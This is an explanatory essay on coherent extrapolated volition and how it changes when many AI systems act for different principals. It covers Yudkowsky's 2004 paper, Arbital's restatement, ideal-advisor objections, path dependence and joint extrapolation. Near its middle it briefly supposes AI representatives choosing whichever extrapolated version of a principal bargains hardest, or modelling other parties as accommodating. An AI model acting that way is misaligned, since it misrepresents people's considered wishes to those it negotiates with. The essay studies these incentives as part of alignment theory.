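# Coherent extrapolated volition with many principals and many AI systems

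## What did coherent extrapolated volition propose, and where does it assume a single AI?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what goal to give an AI far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky published it in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the proposal, one AI would work out what all living people would want if they knew more, had reasoned for longer and had matured together, and it would act on the wishes they would then share. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse, still use CEV as a reference point when they ask whose wishes a superintelligence should serve.

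*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes three problems in building a safe superintelligence. The builders would have to keep its goal stable while it rewrites its own code, find a way of specifying goals that does not kill everyone by accident, and choose something good for it to do. Yudkowsky considered the second problem the hard part. CEV is an answer to the third, and it contains no method for building the machine.

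### Fred and the two boxes

The proposal starts from an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his *decision*. He uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, because Fred would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was, and if he gets box A he will predictably wish he had chosen box B.

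Extrapolating a person's volition means working out, from what they are like now, what they would choose under better conditions. In the box example, the step is so short that it is easy to miss. It is much longer if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions he cannot yet ask, and he might not recognise the person he became. But some of his present wishes already bear on the question. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't yet know what either of those things is.

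The AI would need a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*, to estimate Fred's volition from a model of his mind and whatever else the AI knows. The paper doesn't specify how the procedure would work, but Yudkowsky pictured the AI making changes to a detailed model of each person. It could add new knowledge, let the modeled person think for a year, or see what opinions they would hold after fifty more years of growing up. The AI would only have to predict the results well enough to state their likely range.

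Four conditions define the improvement. The first is that people *knew more*, as in the diamond example. The second is that they *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better. A man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. The third is that they *were more the people they wished they were*. In the example for this condition, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. An AI that could read his mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modeled Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

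The remaining condition is that people *had grown up farther together*. People change through one another, and Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to capture the social forces that make them kinder, not what each person would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. He conceded that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, but thought it no harder to predict than a single mind.

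Because extrapolation can go wrong, Yudkowsky introduced three measures of how far to trust it, which he described as ad hoc. *Spread* is the degree to which the extrapolation fails to settle on one answer, as when the best prediction is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's present self. At short distance, the person would agree as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, as with the verdict on killing Steve, the person would agree only after long education and argument, but would then find the conclusion obvious. At long distance, the present self would find the volition incomprehensible.

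Yudkowsky thought that a person helping another should stay at short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's volitions and too fond of meddling for someone else's good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence needed different precautions, because a machine that fulfils a fatal wish to the letter is hardly distinguishable from a murder weapon.

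### Coherence, and what the AI does without it

*Coherence* connects one person's extrapolated volition to another's. The 2004 paper defines it as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that have little muddle or spread on the point at issue, with no strong disagreement countering it. CEV is the proposal that an AI act on what everyone's extrapolated volitions have in common. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, records that people often also use "CEV" for one person's idealised wishes, which are properly called an extrapolated volition.

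Coherence is a matter of degree. It increases with the number of people who agree and with how strong or settled their wishes are, and it decreases as others actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. It differs from a majority vote because a weak and muddled preference in 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong and clear one in 10%.

The AI needs less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Modest consensus is enough for it to rule out a narrow range of futures, even if the warning comes from selves extrapolated a long way out. Steering humanity into a narrow range of futures requires far more consensus, and a volition's authority to demand this falls quickly as distance and spread increase. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today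 could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Where people's volitions diverge, or where humanity has not made up its mind, the AI should leave the options open and wait. The word "coherent" restricts the AI to acting on the parts of human wishes that agree, as Yudkowsky explained in a remark reproduced in the LessWrong entry. It does not predict that human wishes will agree. If they agree on nothing, the AI may find that humanity wants nothing in the relevant sense. The attempt must then fail visibly and safely, with the AI suspending itself, calling a programmer or shutting down rather than guessing.

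Yudkowsky expected more agreement than current politics suggests, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, bad reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought opposing hatreds, like those between Israelis and Palestinians, tend to cancel, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King points the same way and adds up. This was his conjecture about how extrapolation might turn out. If a first definition of "want" produced no coherence, he would allow a small search over how far to extrapolate and two orders of evaluation, then give up.

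### A first step that can replace itself

Yudkowsky called CEV an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure an AI runs to work out what people want, and did not intend the AI to govern by these rules indefinitely. The procedure is meant to determine what people would want to replace it with, which might be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution, or no machine at all. His reason was that any list of values the programmers wrote down would contain errors they could not see. On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment, he later gave the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have condemned their descendants to glorious deaths in battle if they had programmed a superintelligence with their own values.

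The paper also records that Yudkowsky changed his mind two days after the first draft. He had first treated the rules about coherence and influence as part of the starting procedure, or initial dynamic, but then noticed that a requirement to compromise is hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise. He wanted to require compromise when people write rules, but not when they write the rules for making rules, so that a sufficiently strong agreement could rewrite the whole procedure at once. He therefore reclassified the coherence rules as features of a pleasant world to live in, which belong in the initial dynamic only if they do not block its revision.

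### Fairness to people who might otherwise fight

Much of the paper is about the builders. Yudkowsky held that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else and that a design which favours them gives everybody else a reason to seize the project. He tested this by asking what advice he would want al-Qaeda programmers to follow if they were competent enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own errors. They would reject advice that mentioned him by name or presupposed his values. He would therefore tell them to extrapolate beyond their present selves and to include the whole world, which is also what he proposed to do himself. He thought they would have to give him the same advice, because they could not persuade him to include only Islam.

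This rules out programmers writing the outcomes they favour into the AI, even attractive ones. Yudkowsky thought it a real possibility that 80% of humanity, once extrapolated, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still declined to add a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. He did let the programmers stop the project. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to proceed or halt, but could not steer it.

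### The restatement on Arbital

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* keeps most of this but changes the timing. CEV should be attempted only with great confidence in one's ability to align an AI on a very complicated target, so it is unsuitable for the first advanced system anyone builds. That system should be a Task AGI, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system with competence as broad as a human's or broader. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a Task AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope and achievable with bounded effort, whereas a "Sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. The Task AGI would perform some act large enough to remove the immediate danger, and a second AI might then run CEV. MIRI's own aims appear to have changed in the same way. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly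 AI*, which Wei Dai posted in late 2025, places the switch from a CEV-running sovereign to a limited, correctable AI at around 2016, but is not confident of the date.

The delay also lets people use CEV as something to agree on before the second AI exists. Yudkowsky compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure written into it, and a figure halfway between would satisfy neither, but both might accept an AI that weighs evidence by the rules of probability. People who disagree about values could similarly agree on CEV, and agreement is easier while nobody knows what the AI will conclude. Suppose Alice asks Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to back an AI that follows her extrapolated volition and ignores Bob's. They have no reason to do so unless hers is more likely than Bob's to match their own, and in that case they may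 as well ask for everyone's to count. On this account, extrapolating everyone's volition is a Schelling point, an option that people with different interests settle on because it stands out to all of them.

"Everyone" means all living people, with equal weight, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. The starting group excludes animals and the dead, because the volitions of the living can still lead to protecting animals or consulting the dead if the living would want that on reflection, and because neither group can withdraw political support. Leaving out powerless living people would be unfair, which their relatives might resent, and would complicate the simple rule of including everyone alive.

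A reader's comment on the Arbital page disputes that the boundary is obvious. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist could include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children could speak for future generations. The commenter argues that if the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural method is to give each person enough influence that nobody gains by defecting. Equal weights instead sharply cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project needs.

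The reply under the comment points to two sections added to the page, one of which qualifies the builders' equality. That section addresses the fear that most people, even when extrapolated, would happily own artificial minds as slaves. Arbital suggests that the AI also extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and give them a yes-or-no vote on the result, but no power to amend it. If they voted "no", the AI would rerun the extrapolation without those parts of anyone's decision-making that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If they voted "no" again, the AI would shut down safely or use an agreed fallback.

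### Seven commitments

The 2004 paper and the Arbital page between them commit CEV to seven things, which need not stand or fall together:

1. *Idealise each mind.* Ask what a person would want with more knowledge, more thought and more of the character they aspire to, in place of what they now request.
2. *Idealise people together.* Let the modelled people influence one another as they mature, before anything compares their wishes. Arbital's own summary of the improved conditions omits this one.
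3. *Act only on coherence, and forbid more readily than act.* Disagreement leaves a matter open.
4. *Give every living person equal standing and the builders none extra.* Arbital's contributor vote is an exception, limited to refusal.
5. *Treat the result as a first step that can rewrite itself.* This is why Yudkowsky wanted a collective start: he believed that a collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one and that the reverse is impossible.
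6. *Give people no motive to fight over the AI.* Someone who expects to lose nothing by another team's success has less reason to race or sabotage it.
7. *Have one system with the power to carry the result out.*

### Where the text relies on one system

Yudkowsky never argues for the seventh commitment as a principle, but assumes it in how he describes the project. The introduction to the 2004 paper describes success as a careful team starting a superintelligence before anyone else hastily builds a cruder machine that can improve itself. When he explains why he does not begin with separate individual volitions, he supposes that the population's coherence yields a "single final output decision", which could even settle who counts as a citizen. The programmers eventually make their last choice, and the AI then runs irrevocably. Yudkowsky answered that a really powerful optimisation process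 "could tear apart a god like tinfoil" when asked where the AI would get such power.

His examples also assume an AI with that power. For instance, he hoped a CEV might alter the background rules of human life, such as the rule that people age, weaken and die. By rules he meant apparent laws of nature, and an AI with a capable rival could not guarantee such a rule for everyone. The Arbital version adds a second machine but keeps the assumption of a single AI, because the two run in sequence. The discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the example of a "Friendly sovereign", an AI running something like CEV and "deciding all on its own" what is good in the long term.

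The usual word for such an arrangement is *singleton*, a term from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. Bostrom allows a singleton to contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. An AI that carried out CEV as the 2004 paper describes would be a singleton, at least until it handed control over to whatever humanity preferred.

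The opposite is a *multipolar* world, where there are several powerful actors and none can impose its will on the rest. The two cases also differ in who an AI's *principal* is, meaning the person or group on whose behalf it acts. CEV has one system whose principal is humanity as a whole. In a multipolar world, one AI may act for a government, another for a company and others for individuals, and no system is responsible for combining what they all want.

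In 2004, Yudkowsky considered whether two AI projects would have anything to fight over, leaving aside projects run by people who want to rule the world or who are too careless to suspect their own errors. He wrote that he did not know. He guessed that the two teams would agree that they did not know either, and could agree not to care as long as they remained uncertain. As far as he knew, there was at most one such project at the time.

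## Can each person's values be extrapolated separately?

When several AI systems act for different principals, each system could extrapolate its own principal's volition and leave any combining until later. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in a paper on CEV for individuals, cite a 2010 proposal of this kind by Tarleton. An AI would correct each person's factual errors and let each of them finish reflecting before the extrapolated people negotiated a shared goal for a superintelligence. Such *per-principal extrapolation* idealises each mind, as CEV requires, but may not meet CEV's further requirement to idealise people together. It also fails at the first step if nobody can reliably extrapolate even one person's values.

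### Ideal advisors

Philosophers discussed that last problem long before it came up in AI. A man who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it to be water, wants something that is bad for him. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives another example, in which a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. A simple fix is to say that something is good for a person if they would want it when fully informed.

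Defining a person's good as what they would want if fully informed also has a problem. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and have no wish to look. Several philosophers therefore treat the ideal version as an adviser, so that what is good for a person is what their ideal version would want the actual person to pursue.

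Muehlhauser and Williamson trace the idea of extrapolating a person's values from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton in 1986. For Railton, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and without errors in reasoning. Rosati (1995) called these theories "Ideal Advisor" views and described their apparent appeal. Someone who knew what it would be like to live each of her possible lives could rank them, including lives too different for her to compare now. That ranking would be the standard of her good even if she could never consult it.

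*Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson's term for the extrapolation of one individual, looks much like an ideal-advisor theory but has a different purpose. Ideal-advisor theorists are trying to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so Muehlhauser and Williamson think these theorists owe a clear and plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is a way for an AI to find out what is good for someone, accurately enough to decide what sort of superintelligence to create. It could still work despite some errors that would make a definition fail.

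### Sobel's four objections

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes him as saying that the limitations this approach removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Muehlhauser and Williamson take four objections from Sobel's paper and ask whether each also applies to personal CEV.

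One objection is that a person has more than one ideal advisor, because people's outlooks change. The idealised version of a woman at twenty may give different advice from the idealised version of her at fifty. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary. Combining them requires some way to weigh one advisor's preferences against another's, which raises the same difficulty within a single life as comparing well-being between people. A theorist could claim that all the advisors would agree, but that would need an argument.

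Two more objections concern how an advisor could come to know what all those lives are like. Sobel holds that some lives can be judged only from experience, and that experiencing one life may make it impossible to experience another without bias. A woman who remembers forty years in a convent will not experience a trader's life as the trader does. The best solution he finds is for the advisor to live each life in turn, forget it before the next begins, and recover all the memories at the end. But an advisor who remembers thousands of lives at once shares the outlook of none of them, and remembering a life in that state may be so unlike living it that the advisor misjudges it.

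The same procedure might also drive the advisor insane. A theorist can define an ideal advisor as sane, but perhaps no one could meet that definition, because anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her would be driven insane too.

Sobel's remaining objection is that the advisor might conclude the ordinary person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to how people might view their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. People might be unable to judge the later life fairly because they would keep comparing it with the earlier one. An advisor used to perfection could likewise misjudge an ordinary life that is well worth living.

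### How much of this personal CEV escapes

In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous researcher Gwern examined Sobel's argument at Muehlhauser's request and identified its weak point as the premise that the advisor must never err. Gwern thinks no moral system could meet this standard. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Anyone can therefore invent a case in which the right act depends on whether a program stops, and duty-based ethics would fail on that case just as utilitarianism would. Without the premise, an advisor could be worth consulting even if it forgot things or occasionally contradicted itself.

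Gwern also reports two replies from 2006 graduate theses. Stephen Campbell argued that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argued that an advisor could judge a life by knowing facts about what it is like, without taking on the outlook of the person living it. A reader of Gwern's post adds that if equally well-informed advisors disagree about two lives, perhaps neither is better for that person. These replies suit an AI that needs a usable estimate, but none shows how large its errors would be.

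Muehlhauser and Williamson respond to the four objections by proposing that the AI simulate several versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions then sit in a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. The parliament gives the AI a procedure for combining their views, and because each version follows only one path, none has to live a thousand lives and forget them. They claim that this avoids three of the objections, but concede that the prejudice against ordinary lives may remain.

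The design also has problems, most of which Muehlhauser and Williamson list themselves. No member of the parliament has lived all the lives, so members may misjudge what they have missed. If most of a person's possible paths end in madness, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". And simulations accurate enough to be useful might be beings to whom the AI has obligations. A commenter on the forum version of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asks why a parliament should settle comparisons within a person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to comparisons between people. The objection is fair, but Muehlhauser and Williamson make the weaker claim that they would think themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. This is plausible even if the vote doesn't define those values.

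A commenter named Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, tries to defend the remaining case. People judge changes relative to their current situation, and a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. This habit produces circular preferences, so any extrapolation that aims at consistent values has to remove it. An advisor without the habit, but with an accurate model of the original person, would no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. Another reader notes that an advisor who pitied the ordinary person could recommend raising them to its own level, which must be possible if the AI has already built the advisor.

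Yudkowsky also doubts that living a life is always the best way to judge it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but he does not want that opinion to count as a reason to give him heroin. Most people would agree with him about heroin. But the example works only because his present values decide which experiences teach him something and which corrupt him, and people disagree about whether many other experiences teach or corrupt.

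Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, would limit the advisor differently. He argues that a fully informed self can reasonably want someone to desire something only if the informed self could reliably explain it to them. This limit is attractive for an AI that answers to a living principal, because the principal could check the advice. But it would also rule out most of the long-distance extrapolation that CEV was meant to allow.

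### The same person, in a different order

Suppose Mara has no settled views on ethics and is about to hear two arguments. One is that a promise binds her even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. The other is that only results matter. Whichever she hears first will convince her and give her a standard by which the other looks weak. If she hears the argument about promises first, she will come to believe that promises bind her and that the second argument is clever but mistaken. In the reverse order, she will come to believe that promises matter only for their effects. In both cases, she will have heard both arguments and will know the same facts.

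Let *m* be Mara's present outlook, and let *A* and *B* be the changes that the two arguments make in whoever hears them. Order makes no difference if *B*(*A*(*m*)) = *A*(*B*(*m*)), but here the two sides differ. For an ideal reasoner who adjusts probabilities in light of two pieces of evidence, the rules of probability give the same answer in either order. Correcting Fred's belief about which box holds the diamond is therefore fairly safe. The problem arises with arguments that change how a person weighs later arguments.

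A reader's comment under Oleg Trott's forum post *Alignment* collects many objections of this type. One is from a commenter named Marcello, who pointed out while Yudkowsky was still publishing his metaethics essays that a person's mood on hearing an argument could affect whether they came to trust it. Another, from Wei Dai, is that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values, so an AI could not discover one consistent set of values by placing a person in various simulated lives. A third, from Richard Ngo, is that there is no canonical way to scale up a human being. More memory, quicker thought and a calmer temper are separate changes, and somebody has to decide how much of each to make.

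*Knowing more* lets Mara correct for an influence on her conclusion, such as the order in which she heard the arguments, only if she would disown that influence wherever she ended up. For example, neither later Mara thinks a headache is a reason to reject an argument, so if the AI told them that headaches had affected their judgment, both would correct for it in the same direction.

Knowing that the order of the arguments affects her conclusions does not lead Mara to the same conclusion either way. Suppose that hearing them in one order leads her to value keeping promises, and hearing them in the reverse order does not. In either case, she can accept that the other order would have changed her mind and say that it would have misled her. Each version of Mara has standards by which the order she heard was the better one.

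Mara could agree in advance to average her verdicts over every possible order of the arguments. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, which an AI could at least sample. But averaging requires a scale for weighing the verdicts of different versions of Mara against each other, which is Sobel's problem of too many voices. The warning about order also has to come at some point in the sequence. If she hears it at the start, she may hold back from every argument that follows, and if she hears it at the end, she already has convictions to defend.

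In 2004, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could ask what a person would count as wisdom if they knew more, put the same question to the resulting self, and repeat until the answers stopped changing. Asking what the person would count as wisdom if they were wiser would be circular. He acknowledged that different starting definitions of wisdom might lead to different final answers, each the best by its own criterion, and was content with any that produced a good world to live in.

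Some replies under Trott's post make similar arguments. One grants that human values are path-dependent but argues that there are many futures people would love, so choosing one at random would still turn out very well. Another guesses that the direction of extrapolation is fairly stable for modest improvements, such as someone twice as clever thinking for ten times as long, even if extrapolating further has no single endpoint.

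This attitude is reasonable for one AI choosing on behalf of everyone. It is harder to accept when each principal has an *AI representative*, a system that negotiates for that principal alone. If several extrapolated versions of Mara are all acceptable, her representative can negotiate for whichever one will bargain hardest, and the other parties could not show that it had chosen wrongly.

### Choosing the procedure

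The comment under Trott's post also cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who doubts that different people would have exactly the same values after reflection. The difficulty arises even for one person, because someone has to choose a procedure for idealising her values, and no candidate method for making that choice is satisfactory.

Defining Mara's extrapolated volition as whatever she would want if she had all the relevant information may leave conflicts between her values unresolved. If she values both honesty and kindness, and the two conflict, more information will help her see what she would give up by choosing either one, but not how much each is worth, unless values are themselves facts she could learn. A mind that held all the relevant information would also be so unlike hers that she might fairly ask why its preferences should bind her.

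The AI could instead idealise Mara in whatever way she now prefers. But people are often divided about how they want to reflect, and some would choose a procedure that keeps them from hearing anything that might disturb their faith. It is also unclear why a person's preferences about what to want should always override what they actually want. The AI could try to correct for this by using the procedure Mara would choose after being idealised, but it would need another procedure to idealise her first. If it required only that the idealised Mara approve of the process that produced her, competent brainwashing would meet the requirement.

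Gwern quotes a related objection from the philosopher David Enoch. People who want to know the time have reason to prefer a watch with a good battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *determined* the time, a better battery would improve nothing. Those who think a person's idealised responses make things good for her therefore need another reason to idealise. Muehlhauser and Williamson avoid this by treating personal CEV as a way of finding something out, but an AI that uses it still needs to know what it is trying to find out.

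Some idealisations are still better than others. Reaching for the bleach is a mistake under every plausible one. If every remotely credible version of Mara rejects some future, she has good reason to avoid it, even if those versions agree on little else. Such agreement is a much better basis for vetoes than for detailed plans. Yudkowsky likewise gave coherence between people more authority to rule out futures than to choose them in detail.

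### Extrapolating people alone and together

So far Mara has been on her own. Write *x*ᵢ for what person *i* is like now and *v*ᵢ for her extrapolated volition. In *isolated extrapolation*, each result depends only on that person:

*v*ᵢ = *E*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *E* is the extrapolation procedure, and it may supply as many facts about the world as it likes. In *joint extrapolation*, each result also depends on what everybody else becomes:

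*v*ᵢ = *E*(*x*ᵢ, *v*₋ᵢ)

The term *v*₋ᵢ stands for the extrapolated volitions of everyone except person *i*. An AI can compute isolated extrapolations one person at a time, but joint extrapolation requires a set of results that are consistent with one another. There may be no such set, or several.

Suppose Ana and Ben light candles together every Friday, and on reflection each would keep the ritual only if the other would. Let *a* be 1 if the extrapolated Ana keeps it and 0 if she drops it, and let *b* be the same for Ben. Together, their conditions require only that *a* = *b*. Both could keep the ritual or both could drop it, and the equation gives no reason to prefer either outcome.

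The outcome can depend on the order in which the AI revises people's views. Suppose that early in the extrapolation Ana leans towards keeping the candles and Ben towards dropping them. If the AI revises Ana first, she follows Ben and the ritual ends. If it revises Ben first, he follows Ana and the ritual survives. If it revises both at once, they swap positions at every step and never settle. This order dependence between people can arise even when neither of them is confused about anything.

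If Ana and Ben both prefer the shared ritual to its absence, the AI can choose the ritual. The choice is harder if the ritual changes their values. After twenty more years of Fridays, both would think a life without the candles impoverished, but after twenty years without the ritual, both would remember it as an empty habit they were glad to lose. Since they would approve of whichever future they lived in, the AI needs another rule for choosing, such as continuing what they do now, following what their present selves would prefer, or tossing a coin.

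Extrapolating Ana and Ben separately does not remove the choice. At best, it shows that each wants to keep the ritual if the other does, which leaves their representatives to choose between the same two outcomes. At worst, it holds Ben fixed as he is today, so what is presented as Ana's considered wish depends on his not having thought about it yet. If Ben instead wants the opposite of whatever Ana wants, so that *b* = 1 − *a*, no pair of results is consistent, and a joint extrapolation would have to return no answer.

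### Growing up together, with separate AIs

If each principal's own AI does the extrapolating, it has three ways to handle Yudkowsky's condition that people "had grown up farther together".

An AI that extrapolates only its own principal's values can leave other people out, which isolates the principal, or include its own models of them. If it includes them, Ana's AI simulates Ben and Ben's AI simulates Ana, each with far better access to its own principal than to the other. One AI may conclude that both people would keep the ritual, and the other that both would drop it, even though each conclusion is internally consistent. The AIs would then start negotiating on their principals' behalf from different accounts of how Ana and Ben grew up together, and each would have a motive to imagine the other party as accommodating.

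The AIs can instead run a single joint extrapolation. That would keep what Yudkowsky wanted, but they would have to share detailed models of their principals and agree on the order of revision, a rule for choosing among consistent results, and which influences to include. Yudkowsky thought that a CEV might judge some social forces not worth extrapolating, and his example was the search for the most appealing trash-talk television. A single system extrapolating everyone would at least apply one standard, whereas a government's AI extrapolating the government alone could exclude foreign criticism on the same grounds.

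If people's values are extrapolated separately, negotiating afterwards does not make up for the loss of their influence on each other. Suppose Ana's family and Ben's have despised each other for generations, but each would lose its contempt after long acquaintance with the other. Both may keep their contempt if they are extrapolated separately, and their representatives will then bargain over how to accommodate two hatreds. A good bargain might keep the families from harming each other, but it would not remove their desire to do so.

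Extrapolating each person in isolation still has advantages. A charismatic or very numerous group cannot pull Ana's extrapolated volition towards its own if the procedure never lets her meet it. An error in the model of Ben does not spread to the model of Ana. She can also examine her own result without trusting anyone else's AI. Whether these protections justify the isolation depends on whether long contact between people mostly improves them, which Yudkowsky offered as a hope.

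### Predicting an answer is not extrapolating a volition

Everything above assumes an AI that can predict people. Researchers can test a language model on the simplest version of this by giving it an interview with someone, or that person's earlier answers, and having it predict their answers to new questions. A fair score has to allow for people changing their own answers when asked the same question two weeks later. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can predict what Yudkowsky called "ground zero", a person's actual decision with no extrapolation.

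A closer test would ask the model to predict what people will think after reading the evidence and arguing with one another, then have them do both and compare their views with the prediction. This would measure how well the model predicts real changes of mind. But the test would cover only days, while Yudkowsky imagined watching a person's opinions over fifty years, and the model would partly be predicting the effect of what the organisers chose to present first.

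Yudkowsky meant CEV to capture the volition of a population, and did not think it needed great accuracy about individuals. He suggested that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something after extrapolation, while being much less sure about any one of them. If an AI correctly gives each of 2,700 people an 80% chance of agreeing, and the chances are independent, it can be about 99% confident that the share who agree will fall in that range, even though its best guess about any one person has a 20% chance of being wrong.

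Extrapolating each principal's values separately gives up much of this advantage. An AI that represents one person has to predict that person's answer, so its errors cannot cancel out across a crowd. An AI that represents a whole country keeps the benefit, although averaging does not correct errors it makes about everyone, such as a mistaken theory of how people change when they reflect. Yudkowsky also noted that a ban on simulations detailed enough to be conscious might limit how accurately an AI could predict any individual.

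An AI could predict a person's choices accurately without knowing what he wants. In his comment on personal CEV, Yudkowsky observes that an accurate model of the man with the glass will predict that he drinks the bleach. To work out what the man wants, an AI has to separate his values from his beliefs, replace the false beliefs, and run the decision again. Yudkowsky expected most of the practical difficulty of CEV to lie in this process, because an accurate model of a human being would be messy, with no separate part for values.

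The collection of objections under Trott's post credits an extreme version of the problem to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He thought that working out what a person wants would be tremendously hard even for an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The table would show what Mara says after hearing about promises first and what she says after hearing about them second, but not which answer her representative should believe.

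## Must the starting point be collective?

Extrapolating each person's volition separately would stop a majority from overruling anyone. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky asked why he should not propose this. An AI could give every individual their own wish, and people who preferred to go along with the majority could let their own extrapolated volitions choose that. He replied that this might be a good arrangement to end up with, but it could not be the starting point. The essay's first title, "Collective Volition", which Yudkowsky (2004) announced in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, reflected this view.

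### The one-way argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. *The builders' rules may be wrong.* An AI that serves separate volitions needs rules for where one person's domain ends and how people may affect each other. Programmers have to write these rules before anyone's volition can shape them.
2. *Separate volitions cannot rewrite the rules.* Each volition settles what happens to its own person, and none has authority over the rules between people.
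3. *The change works in only one direction.* A collective procedure can decide to become an individual one, but an individual procedure cannot decide to become collective.
4. *Caution therefore favours the collective start.* If it is a mistake, people can leave it, whereas a mistake in the individual procedure would last for ever.

In a mailing-list message from June 2004, Yudkowsky explained why a collective volition could revise its own rules. The function that worked out what people want would also determine what the AI's code should be. He did not picture the volition as something outside the AI that the AI tries to satisfy.

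One reader objected that people who believe in an inalienable right should at least have power over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that building this in would choose the individual procedure on everyone's behalf. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he would be wrong to design a start that allows coercion. But he was not sure that it is, and he would have preferred the individual start if that had been the one people could leave.

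Yudkowsky used infants as one of his cases for a collective starting point. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult; the expectation that it will grow up comes from its genes and parents. An AI that looked only at what is in the infant's mind might turn it into an extremely capable infant that never becomes a person in the usual sense. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise lack the wish to be rescued, as others would define rescue. A collective procedure could require every child to grow up before choosing its own path. It could also let infants go their own way, and he allowed that a distant civilisation might think this right. He objected to the individual procedure because it makes the choice before anyone has thought about it.

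He made the same point about who counts as an individual. An individual procedure needs a list of individuals before it can run, whereas a collective one can start with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees.

These are good reasons to start with a procedure that reaches a single decision, but they do not show that the procedure must count everyone. An AI that extrapolated only its lead programmer could also rewrite its own code, protect infants and decide to include the rest of humanity. The Arbital page leaves animals out of the starting group partly because extrapolated humans could add them later, whereas including them from the start could make an error permanent. It concedes that the same reasoning would allow the project's contributors to extrapolate only themselves. Fairness and the wish to avoid a fight rule that out, and principals with separate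 AIs can use both reasons to defend their own arrangement.

### Bargaining into a collective procedure

Separate volitions can rewrite the rules only if the builders allow it. They cannot if the AI enforces only fixed boundaries. But if it also enforces agreements, everyone could agree to replace the boundaries with a collective procedure, and a single clause in the original code would be enough to permit this. When several AI systems act for different principals, the rules between them are mostly laws, treaties and customs, which the parties can renegotiate.

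In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) models mathematically how separate parties might come under one agreement, with linked carbon markets as the main example. The parties sign binding agreements that can nest inside one another, and each agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers. Heitzig proves that if the parties ever reach an agreement covering all of them, they keep it, even when any single member may cancel it. A carbon market is much simpler than a procedure for working out what humanity wants, and the proof does not cover people whose values change after they sign. Still, the parties in the model move from separate decisions to a common one, a route Yudkowsky thought was unavailable.

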